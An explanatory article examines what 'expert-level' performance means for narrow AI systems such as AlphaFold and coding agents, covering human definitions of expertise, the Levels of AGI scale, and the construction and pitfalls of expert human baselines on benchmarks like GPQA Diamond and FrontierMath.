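# Expert-level AI in narrow domains: what counts as expert performance

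## What makes a person an expert, and how can a machine be compared with one?

In artificial intelligence, expert-level performance means doing a task as well as people who are highly skilled at it. Researchers and companies often claim it for narrow systems, which are built or used for a single, clearly bounded kind of work. Two common examples are AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run programs in repeated steps to finish a software task. Whether such a system has reached expert level depends partly on its results and partly on what makes a person an expert, and psychologists, sociologists and licensing bodies have answered that question differently.

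### Credentials, reputation and performance

One way to identify an expert is by training and time served. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, traces this approach to the medieval guilds, which took apprentices at about 14 and bound them to a master for around seven years. Most guilds inspected a journeyman's best work before admitting him as a master. Degrees, licences and years in post serve much the same purpose today. Researchers rely on them too. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of eye-tracking research in which six of eight radiology studies chose their experts by training level or years of experience alone.

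Expertise can also be defined by recognition from others. Outsiders often cannot judge specialist work, so they ask other specialists whom to trust. Some theorists go further and hold that a person becomes an expert only when a reasonably large group considers them one. *Pseudoexpertise* reviews these accounts and adopts the weaker view that experts need superior knowledge and skill, but also need an audience that grants them authority if they are to advise laypeople.

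Ericsson himself uses neither of these and looks instead at what people can do. He reserves the term "expert performance" for superior, reproducible performance on representative tasks, so a single brilliant result is not enough, nor is skill at an exercise remote from the real work. Chess masters qualify because they almost always beat recreational players in tournaments, and medical specialists because they diagnose a disease correctly far more often than advanced students do. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) contrast such measurement with indirect signs of expertise such as raters' estimates, credentials and education.

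The word "superior" implies a comparison, so novices must take a test of expertise as well as experts. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that if a test fails to separate the two groups, either the experts are not experts or the test is a poor one.

### How often the three disagree

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, compared all three measures in the same people. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would do on factual questions from their field. They then answered five to ten such questions alone, and answered them again after seeing one another's estimates and, in most cases, discussing them.

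Peer ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). People's self-ratings agreed closely with their peers' ratings of them. In the final round, correlations between peer rating and size of error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative figure means that better-regarded people came closer to the truth. None of the six was statistically significant. Groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to rule out a moderate link, and most of the final correlations were negative, as expected. Still, reputation did not identify the most accurate person, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that only a test can. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result for 76 participants in an exercise on natural resource management. Title, age and affiliation made no clear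 difference to accuracy, although people with publications judged their own uncertainty somewhat better.

In medicine, there is little evidence that years in practice are a good measure of expertise. *Systematic review* (2005), an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. Performance fell with experience on every outcome in 32 of them (52%) and rose on every outcome in only one. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviewed 63 evaluations published since then, with less negative results. It found a positive or partly positive link in 43%, no link in 35%, and a negative or partly negative link in 22%. Experience was associated with safer care mainly in surgery. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026)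 likewise found generally lower mortality among older surgeons' patients, but the three studies of non-surgical care tended to favour younger doctors. All 17 studies in that review were observational and none had a low risk of bias, so the safest reading is that experience has no dependable effect across medicine as a whole.

Examination scores predict performance better than years of experience do. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of the certification exam had a 7-day death rate 8.0% lower, in relative terms, than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter; the average rate was 3.5%. The overall ratings that the same doctors received at the end of residency, their supervised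 training, predicted none of the outcomes. However, according to *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, residency ratings of professionalism and communication do track what patients later report about their doctors' behaviour.

Experience is also a weak guide to skill among programmers. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), Peitek, Mucke and colleagues asked 37 people to read up to 32 short pieces of Java code and work out what each would produce. They scored each person by correct answers per minute. Years of programming correlated with this score at only 0.15, and the hours that professionals spent programming each week at 0.06. People's ratings of themselves against their peers correlated at 0.59. Most of the participants were students, and reading short algorithms is a small part of software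 work, so these figures are weak evidence about senior engineers on large projects. But an earlier review, *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), also judged years of experience an overly simple measure, and suggested that individual differences probably matter more after the first several years.

Feedback may explain part of this pattern. Burgman and colleagues note that judgement improves with experience in fields like weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. Ericsson's examples of recognised experts who sometimes do no better than novices come from stock picking, psychotherapy and forecasting. In at least the first two, practitioners can work for years without clear feedback.

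### What each definition asks of a machine

Someone who defines expertise by credentials will give the machine a licensing exam, which is easy to run and has a pass mark that people already respect. But the doctors Gray and colleagues studied had all completed years of supervised work with patients, and their exam scores distinguished the better doctors from the worse within that group. A language model that passes the same exam has not done that work, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would treat a patient.

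If recognition makes someone an expert, a machine can be tested by showing its work to specialists or by seeing whether they come to rely on it. The workshop results cast doubt on this test, because specialists formed firm and consistent views of one another's ability, sometimes after introductions of about a minute, and those views were a poor guide to accuracy. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It draws on an account in which people achieve expert status by negotiating with an audience, cultivating skills and exercising moral judgement. The paper argues that generative AI does none of this, and that solving problems somewhat as people do does not make a system an expert.

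The objection is weaker against Ericsson's definition, which concerns only results. The best chess programs beat every grandmaster, even though they hold no title and belong to no profession. Under this definition, a machine can be tested by giving it and people the same representative tasks and comparing their scores. Most of the evidence about AlphaFold and coding agents comes from such comparisons, where the difficulty is in choosing the tasks and the people.

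### The terms of the comparison

A general system handles a wide range of tasks. A chatbot, for example, can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a short program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also classes systems as general-purpose if developers can adapt them to many tasks, and gives self-driving cars as an example of narrow systems. A coding agent can be both, because the language model inside it is usually a general system and the agent is narrow only in how people use it.

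A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Specialists in the relevant field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). A fair comparison also requires matching conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people and systems get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.

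The reference population is the group of people whose results set the baseline, and the choice of group can decide the outcome. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a question about people in general. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning experiments, instead drew its baseline from 24 people with directly relevant research experience. At least two of them attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. A system must therefore equal the best of two or more specialists to match the baseline, which is harder than equalling their average. Romero and colleagues complain that many claims of "human-level" AI rest on comparisons with whichever people were easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers.

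A percentile gives a score's place within the reference population:

percentile = 100 × (number of people who score lower) ÷ (number of people in the population)

The Levels of AGI scale sets the threshold for "Expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. A translation system at that level outscores nine in ten working translators. The restriction to skilled adults matters a good deal. Suppose that one adult in 200 programs for a living, and that a system outscores every non-programmer and exactly half of the programmers on the same test. The system is at the 99.75th percentile of all adults but the 50th percentile of programmers.

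### Two machines and two jobs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds. The chain usually folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids as a string of letters. It also uses databases of related proteins from other organisms, because positions in the chain that change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape. It predicts where the protein's atoms sit in space and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The latest major version, AlphaFold 3, also accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and predicts how they fit together with the protein.

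Structural biologists mostly determine protein shapes by experiment. They choose a protein that bears on a biological question, get cells to produce it, purify it, and crystallize it or freeze it in a thin film of ice. They record how the sample scatters X-rays or electrons, build a model of the atoms that fits the data, check the model for errors, and work out what the shape implies about the protein's function. A hard case can take years. The predictor produces something like the atomic model without the experiment, but biologists still have to choose the question and do the laboratory work and most of the interpretation. A smaller community of computational specialists predicts shapes from sequence alone and tests its methods against unpublished structures in a blind contest called CASP.

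A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language and a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, and produces a set of edits. It searches the files, changes some of them, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and tries again. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark that sets such tasks using real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. To succeed, a system has to understand the report, find the relevant files, track how parts of the code depend on one another and write the fix.

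Estimates of how much of a programmer's week this covers vary widely. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers, coding took about 11% of the working week, debugging 9%, and meetings and other communication 12%, with the rest spread over design, code review and many smaller duties. The sample was 484 developers at Microsoft, according to *Knowledge Activation* (2026). In a smaller field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), writing code took 29%, debugging 14%, running tests 10% and meetings 17%. The core of the agent's task therefore takes up about a fifth of the week in the survey and about half in the field study. Agents can help with some of the remaining work, such as code review and documentation. But an agent that fixes a reported bug starts only after someone has noticed the bug, decided that it matters and written it up.

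## Which AI systems have been called expert-level, and on what scale?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI scale in *Position*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They suggested grading progress towards it in steps, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, instead of arguing over a single threshold. They released the first version in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

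### The rows and columns

The scale is a grid whose rows grade performance compared with people and whose columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A general system's tasks must include learning new skills but need not include physical tasks. Such a system reaches a level by meeting the level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may exceed that threshold on some.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
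|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's detectors of toxic comments; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about images; IBM's Watson; leading language models on some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding | None yet |
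| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers such as Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold; AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go); Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

The Expert row holds a grammar checker and two image generators. AlphaFold is two rows higher, and simple coding by language models is one row lower. The judgement of language models in the 2025 revision still dates from September 2023, when coding agents could do far less than they can now. The revision renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which grades generality in finer steps than two columns, still uses the older name.

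Morris and colleagues place language models in their grid twice, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent narrow AI for a few tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. This is right about essays and simple code, but it leaves out the overall rating of Emerging AGI.

The bottom row, level 0, is for systems that are not AI, so it includes calculator software even though a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. The other rows rank AI systems by performance.

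### Who counts as skilled

From the Competent row up to the Exceptional row, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* applies the scale to newer models. Todd gives a practical reason for the rule, arguing that beating a randomly chosen person means little because employers do not hire people at random. Other definitions of AGI use a different group. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, which would be a much lower bar for a coding test.

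The skilled-adults rule does not specify how much skill a person needs to count. Fluency in English is a modest requirement, and most people who meet it do not write for a living. If an equally modest requirement applied to programming, the reference population would include students and hobbyists as well as professional engineers. The choice of requirement can move a system from one row to another, as an example with invented numbers shows.

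Suppose 1,000 professional programmers and 9,000 students and hobbyists enter an online programming contest. A coding agent takes the same test and outscores 600 of the professionals and 8,900 of the others.

percentile among all entrants = 100 × (600 + 8,900) ÷ 10,000 = 95

percentile among working professionals = 100 × 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60

The agent is comfortably Expert among all entrants and Competent among professionals. The skilled-adults rule allows either rating because everyone in the contest can program. The rating among all entrants also depends on who enters. If another 40,000 beginners join and all score below the agent, it has beaten 49,500 out of 50,000 people. That puts it at the 99th percentile and in the Exceptional row, although its score is the same and it still loses to 400 professionals.

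Real tests have the same problem. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives applicants for performance engineering jobs a timed exercise in making code run faster. Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that more than 1,000 people have completed it and that dozens of them now work at the company. A system at the 90th percentile of 1,000 applicants would score below about 100 of them, and those 100 could include everyone who was hired.

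Human performance also depends on tools and time. A reader of Todd's essay objected that any human level depends on what the tester allows, since a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues leave the question open but suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

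### The reasons behind the placements

Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate. A firm classification would need a standard set of tasks, which they outline but do not supply. They argue for only a few of the placements, and their argument for DALL-E 2 does not follow their own rule. They rate this image generator as Expert because its pictures are "of higher quality than most people are able to draw". The rule requires a system to match at least nine in ten people who can draw, but most people draw badly, and "most" could mean just over half. DALL-E 2 might have passed a proper test against hobby artists or even illustrators, but the paper does not include one.

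"Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert, which places it at the 90th percentile of people who draw. The paper keeps it out of the level above because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible lettering. These faults also make the Expert rating harder to defend, since a competent illustrator rarely gives a hand six fingers. The paper adds that the system may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work, and skilled prompt writers sell theirs online. By this reasoning, its level depends partly on who is using it.

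The authors knew about this kind of problem, since they fault an earlier definition of AGI for leaving open "which people?" and "what tasks?". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly argues that the phrase "better than the average human" conceals choices about the people, the tasks, and the conditions of access and effort. Changing either the people or the conditions could move DALL-E 2 down a row.

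AlphaFold's comparison group is much more demanding. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman because it predicts structures "above the level of the world's top scientists". Top scientists are the right kind of group for the top row, but they use software to make these predictions. In the CASP contest, AlphaFold's human rivals are research teams that write and run their own prediction programs. Stockfish is in the same row because no chess player can beat it. Chess players compete without a computer, so "better than every human" covers two rather different comparisons.

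### "AI as an Expert" is a working relationship

The same paper also uses "expert" as a level on a separate scale for autonomy. The scale has six levels, which describe how people and an AI system divide the work: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, and agent. A consultant does a substantial part of the job, but only when a person calls on it. An expert leads the work, while the person gives guidance and feedback or does smaller parts of it. An agent is fully autonomous.

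Google DeepMind grades AlphaFold's performance as Superhuman. It also gives the use of AI to advance scientific discovery, such as in protein folding, as an example of "AI as an Expert", but that label describes who leads the work rather than how well the system performs. Google DeepMind thinks an Exceptional narrow system could make this "expert" relationship possible and an Expert AGI would make it likely. It also stresses that people may choose to give a system less autonomy than its abilities would permit.

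Biologists' use of AlphaFold suggests that it rarely leads research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which researchers determine protein structures by experiment has hardly changed since AlphaFold's release. Researchers appear to use its predictions to assist and complement experiments. Kellogg Insight, a Northwestern University publication, describes one case from Hill and Stein's work. A laboratory studying zebrafish reproduction had identified an important protein but lacked the expertise to determine its structure, so the scientists obtained a prediction and used it to plan further experiments on the protein's function. AlphaFold acted as a consultant in the paper's sense, because the scientists had chosen the question and ran the experiments. Fortune (2025) reports that many graduate biology students now learn to use AlphaFold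 as a standard tool.

Coding has moved the other way, toward more autonomy. The autonomy table gives speeding up programming with a code-generating model as an example of AI as a consultant. That fit the assistants of 2023, which mostly wrote short passages of code on request. A present-day coding agent does most of the work on a bug report, and the programmer may only review the result. This is closer to the "expert" relationship, regardless of the code's quality.

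### What speakers have meant since 2025

Recent claims about coding seldom use the 90th percentile. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" on the hiring exercise described above. This is weaker evidence for a Superhuman rating than the quote suggests, because the humans were job applicants working under a two-hour limit and the model's score came from a method that makes several attempts and selects among them. In an ordinary session, according to Hume, the model roughly matched the best two-hour human result, which was achieved with heavy use of an earlier Claude model. With unlimited time, the fastest human solution was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced.

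Hume's figures also show how much a score can depend on the set-up. The exercise counts the clock cycles a program needs on a simulated chip, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session, 1,579 after two hours in a special harness (the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions), and 1,363 after many hours in an improved harness. Anthropic acknowledges that the exercise does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts engineers develop over years.

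A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented the model as the company's first to perform "at or above a human expert level". The evidence was GDPval, a set of well-specified work tasks from 44 occupations, on which expert judges compared the model's output with that of industry professionals. The model won 49.8% of the comparisons and tied about 21%, for a combined 70.9%. "Expert level" here means doing at least as well as an experienced professional on individual tasks. Converting the result to a percentile would require knowing how the professionals compare with one another. The announcement also uses "expert-level" to describe the difficulty of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, of which the model solved 40.3%.

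In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google (2025) use a stricter standard. They call their system's programs expert-level because the programs beat the best methods people had produced. The system, ERA, uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and a search procedure to decide which versions to develop further. In one test, ERA wrote 87 programs for combining genetic data from different laboratories, and 40 of them outscored every published method on a public leaderboard. In another, it forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States with an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official combined forecast.

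Beating the best existing entry is harder than reaching the 90th percentile. But the comparison was uneven in some respects. The COVID-19 test was retrospective, while the teams that ERA outscored had submitted their forecasts week by week during the season. Aygün and colleagues credit the system's success to its ability to search exhaustively, which no human programmer could match. During development, they used a more ordinary measure, ERA's average percentile rank in 16 practice competitions on Kaggle, a website for data-analysis contests. As in the invented contest above, those ranks depend on who chose to enter.

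By late 2026, a common standard was to compare an agent's work with a single human solution to each task. In a test covered by EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026), each agent had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, which was then scored on hidden test cases. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert's solution on 86 of 100 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can carry out stages of building a language model, also uses a human-built reference for each task as its baseline. Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed such baselines. These are strong results, but one solution per task gives little information about the range of human skill. A narrow win might put the agent just above the middle of the profession if a typical specialist wrote the solution, or near the top if one of the best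 specialists did.

Sometimes "expert" refers only to the people who wrote the test. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 "expert-authored" tasks, each a change that a practising engineer requested in a real software project. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.3%, which is the average credit it earned under each task's grading criteria. The reference solution always scores full marks on these criteria. The 67.3% does not mean that the model outperformed two-thirds of engineers, or that it is two-thirds as good as one.

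Todd instead limits the claim by task length. He calls current models expert-level at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is more reserved, although the company sells its own coding agent, Devin. It judges that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", because models struggle to work out what users intend, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. The best model scored 45.5% on its benchmark, which uses strict criteria for whether code is fit to merge into a project.

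Some writers on AlphaFold do not compare it with people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists it as narrow AI and reserves the label "expert-competitive" for general systems. Its one tentative example of such a system is OpenAI's o3 model with added tools, at least for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. It also rejects the idea of a single human level because people differ so much in their ability at any kind of work. After DeepMind broke up the dedicated AlphaFold team in 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* concluded that the project had largely completed its scientific mission, "by the benchmark the company chose".

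## How is an expert human baseline built and checked?

GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, has two published expert baselines. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists 81.2% for specialists who helped to build the test and 69.7% for a group that OpenAI recruited. Both groups answered questions in fields where they worked at doctoral level. In December 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, which is two points above the recruited group and almost ten points below the specialists who helped to build the test.

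To build a baseline, testers decide who counts as an expert, recruit some, and set their pay, time and tools. They then give the experts the same task as the AI, score the answers and estimate the error. Each of these choices can change the result, and readers can account for that only if the testers report what they did.

A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found that human baselines were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI, according to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

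### Why safety reports need expert scores

AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their new models in documents called model reports. Some of these tests measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A score of 60% on such a test is hard to interpret without a comparison. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, argue that the most useful comparison is usually with human experts. A model that scores below them probably lacks expert skill, so a developer can use the expert score as a threshold for ruling out a risk. Scoring above the threshold is weaker evidence that a model has expert skill, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

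Under STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualified them and how they were recruited. They should also report the participants' scores with a measure of uncertainty, describe the participants' time, tools and incentives, and disclose any difference between the human test and the model's. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly run baseline can satisfy it if the developer describes it fully. But a bad baseline can distort the safety judgement, because if the experts are rushed or poorly motivated, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

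In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three, and the differences on the other three could have been due to chance.

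### Choosing the experts

For GPQA, an expert was someone who had a doctorate in the relevant field or was studying for one. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills that involve computing, required a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. Its developers checked applicants' résumés. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests protein design, had similar requirements and a preference for people who had used tools such as AlphaFold. Seven of its 11 recruits had that experience. The other four were qualified scientists but may have been learning the tools during the test.

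A field can also be too broad a category for matching experts to questions. A physicist who studies stars may be little better than a chemist at answering a question about superconductors. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests the ability to predict experimental results, therefore matched people to tasks by subfield.

These requirements are mostly credentials, which are an uncertain guide to performance, so people who meet them can still differ widely in skill. This makes the size of the group important, especially for claims about the 90th percentile, the "Expert" threshold on the Levels of AGI scale. If testers pick n experts at random, each has a 90% chance of falling below that point, which gives:

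chance that at least one is above the 90th percentile = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

A random group of five people has a 41% chance of including at least one from the top tenth. The chance rises to 65% for ten people and reaches 90% for 22. The protein-design baseline had 11 people, and a random group of that size would have a 69% chance.

Experts are never recruited at random. Screening for experience should raise the chance of finding highly skilled people, but advertising on freelance websites may lower it, because the most accomplished specialists usually have good jobs and little interest in extra work. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose such biases, for example if all the experts come from one research group. They also repeat Wei and colleagues' advice to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, based on the size of the difference the test should be able to detect.

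### Pay, time and tools

*ABC-Bench* paid $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. This gave people a reason to hurry, since the pay worked out to $200 an hour for someone who finished in one hour but only $40 an hour for someone who used all five. GPQA's developers paid close to $100 an hour on average and offered large bonuses for correct answers. *TasteVal*, the test of judgement in planning experiments, valued its specialists' time at $119 an hour.

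*TasteVal* also paid each specialist to spend 4 to 16 hours preparing, by reading about the relevant field and writing a short review of it. At that stage, they knew the problem only in outline. Without this preparation, the test would partly have measured who was up to date, because even a good researcher may not have followed a topic for some time, while a language model has usually been trained on much of the published work.

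Time limits can lower human scores. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI held a contest to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that teams of four or five had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, or just under 12 minutes per problem. Teams could divide the work, but contestants who answered a later survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done much better with more time. The AI system in the comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini, took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

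Some testers ask experts how long a task would take instead of timing the work. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, checked such estimates by having other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. The estimates averaged 1.70 hours, 24% more than the 1.37 hours the work actually took. Such an error would be serious in the timed baselines for software tasks, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.

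Most recent baselines allow the internet but forbid AI assistance. That rule is hard to enforce because search engines display AI-generated answers. The protein-design testers had participants install browser extensions that block these answers. *ABC-Bench* took screenshots of people's work through the freelance platform and compared their submissions with answers from AI models. If people break the rule, the human baseline partly measures AI performance. A drawback of the ban is that specialists who normally work with an AI assistant must do without it.

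### Giving people and machines the same task

Small differences in a test's format can have large effects on scores. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. Test-takers pick a single correct answer in one version and have to identify all the correct answers in a harder version. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version. On the harder one, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, according to Reed and colleagues, so only the harder version showed a difference between the models.

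The same mismatch affects one of the six comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Reed and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who saw only the two scores would overestimate the model's lead.

*TasteVal* took unusual care to give specialists and models the same conditions. Both proposed experiments in writing, and the same coding agent ran them without being told whether a person or a model had written the instructions. Both were limited to 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours overall. Even so, people found the set-up harder to use. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per human run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because people had described the experiment too vaguely. The human rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten, so they were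 evidently learning. Rejected proposals used no computing time, and *TasteVal* does not treat them as clear evidence that the experts underperformed. They still took up the experts' time and attention, and a practice session might have prevented some of the rejections.

Running a baseline can also reveal faults in the test. When the independent experts worked through the 96 tasks from *APEX-Agents*, they exposed minor problems in 10%, such as faults in the instructions or the grading criteria. The developers then looked for similar problems in the remaining tasks. Errors can be more common in mathematics, even though answers there are supposed to be clear-cut. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The human contest was scored before those corrections.

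### When experts' answers decide which questions stay

The higher of the two GPQA Diamond baselines has a different problem, which comes from how the developers chose the questions. They started with a larger set of four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two specialists other than its writer tried each question, as did three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The specialists answered 65% of the full set correctly. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) puts the figure at 74% after discounting questions that the specialists judged to be flawed, but the GPQA developers made that adjustment because the specialists had recognised their own mistakes in those cases.

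The developers kept a question for Diamond if both specialists got it right, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-specialists also had to get it wrong. The aim was to find 198 questions that were sound but very hard for non-specialists. The 81.2% is the accuracy of the same specialists whose answers helped select the questions. Every question had at least one correct answer from its two specialists, so their average could not have fallen below 50%, however little they knew.

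For a simplified estimate of how much this could matter, suppose all the questions are equally hard and each specialist has a 65% chance of answering any one of them correctly.

both specialists right: 0.65 × 0.65 = 42%

exactly one right: 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 46%

neither right: 0.35 × 0.35 = 12%

Removing the questions that neither specialist answered correctly raises the average score from 65% to 74%. Also removing a little under half of the questions that only one specialist answered correctly raises it to 81%. Selection alone could therefore explain the whole rise, even if the remaining questions were no easier for the specialists. But questions do differ in difficulty, and some of those removed were probably flawed, so part of the rise may be genuine.

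Giving the chosen questions to new people helps estimate how much selection raised the original score. OpenAI's recruits scored 69.7% on them, 11.5 points lower than the first group. If the recruits were as able and as motivated as that group, selection raised the original score by about 11.5 points. They may not have been, so this is a rough estimate. But the lower score is the better baseline for a model, because the questions were chosen without using the recruits' answers or the model's.

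The selection biased the non-specialists' score downward. They scored 34% on the wider set but 21.9% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Each question had three non-specialists, and it entered Diamond only if most of them failed, so at most one could be right and their average could not exceed 33%. Random guessers would have averaged about 17% on questions chosen this way.

These figures are easily attributed to the wrong source or question set. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the 69.7% to "the paper", although the figure from GPQA's developers is 81.2%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* introduces the 198 Diamond questions with figures of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but these come from the wider set. Readers may therefore find an expert baseline for Diamond of 65%, 70% or 81%, depending on the source.

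### Average, best and team scores

After choosing the people and questions, testers have to combine many human scores into one baseline. The FrontierMath contest shows how much the baseline depends on the method used. About 40 people competed in eight teams. Roughly half were subject specialists and the rest were exceptional undergraduates. They could search the web and write code but not use generative AI. The winning team received $1,000.

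The contest used seven general problems and 16 advanced ones. Epoch AI matched the advanced problems to the contestants' specialities so that the contest would test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but make up only 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also estimated the scores for the full benchmark's mix.

| | Score in the contest | Estimate for the full benchmark |
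|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| Best team | 26% | not given |
| Solved by at least one of the eight teams | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% |

The model scored higher than the average team but lower than the best one. The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Counting every problem that any team solved corrects for this, but it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI concluded that a fair human baseline for the contest was between 20% and 30%.

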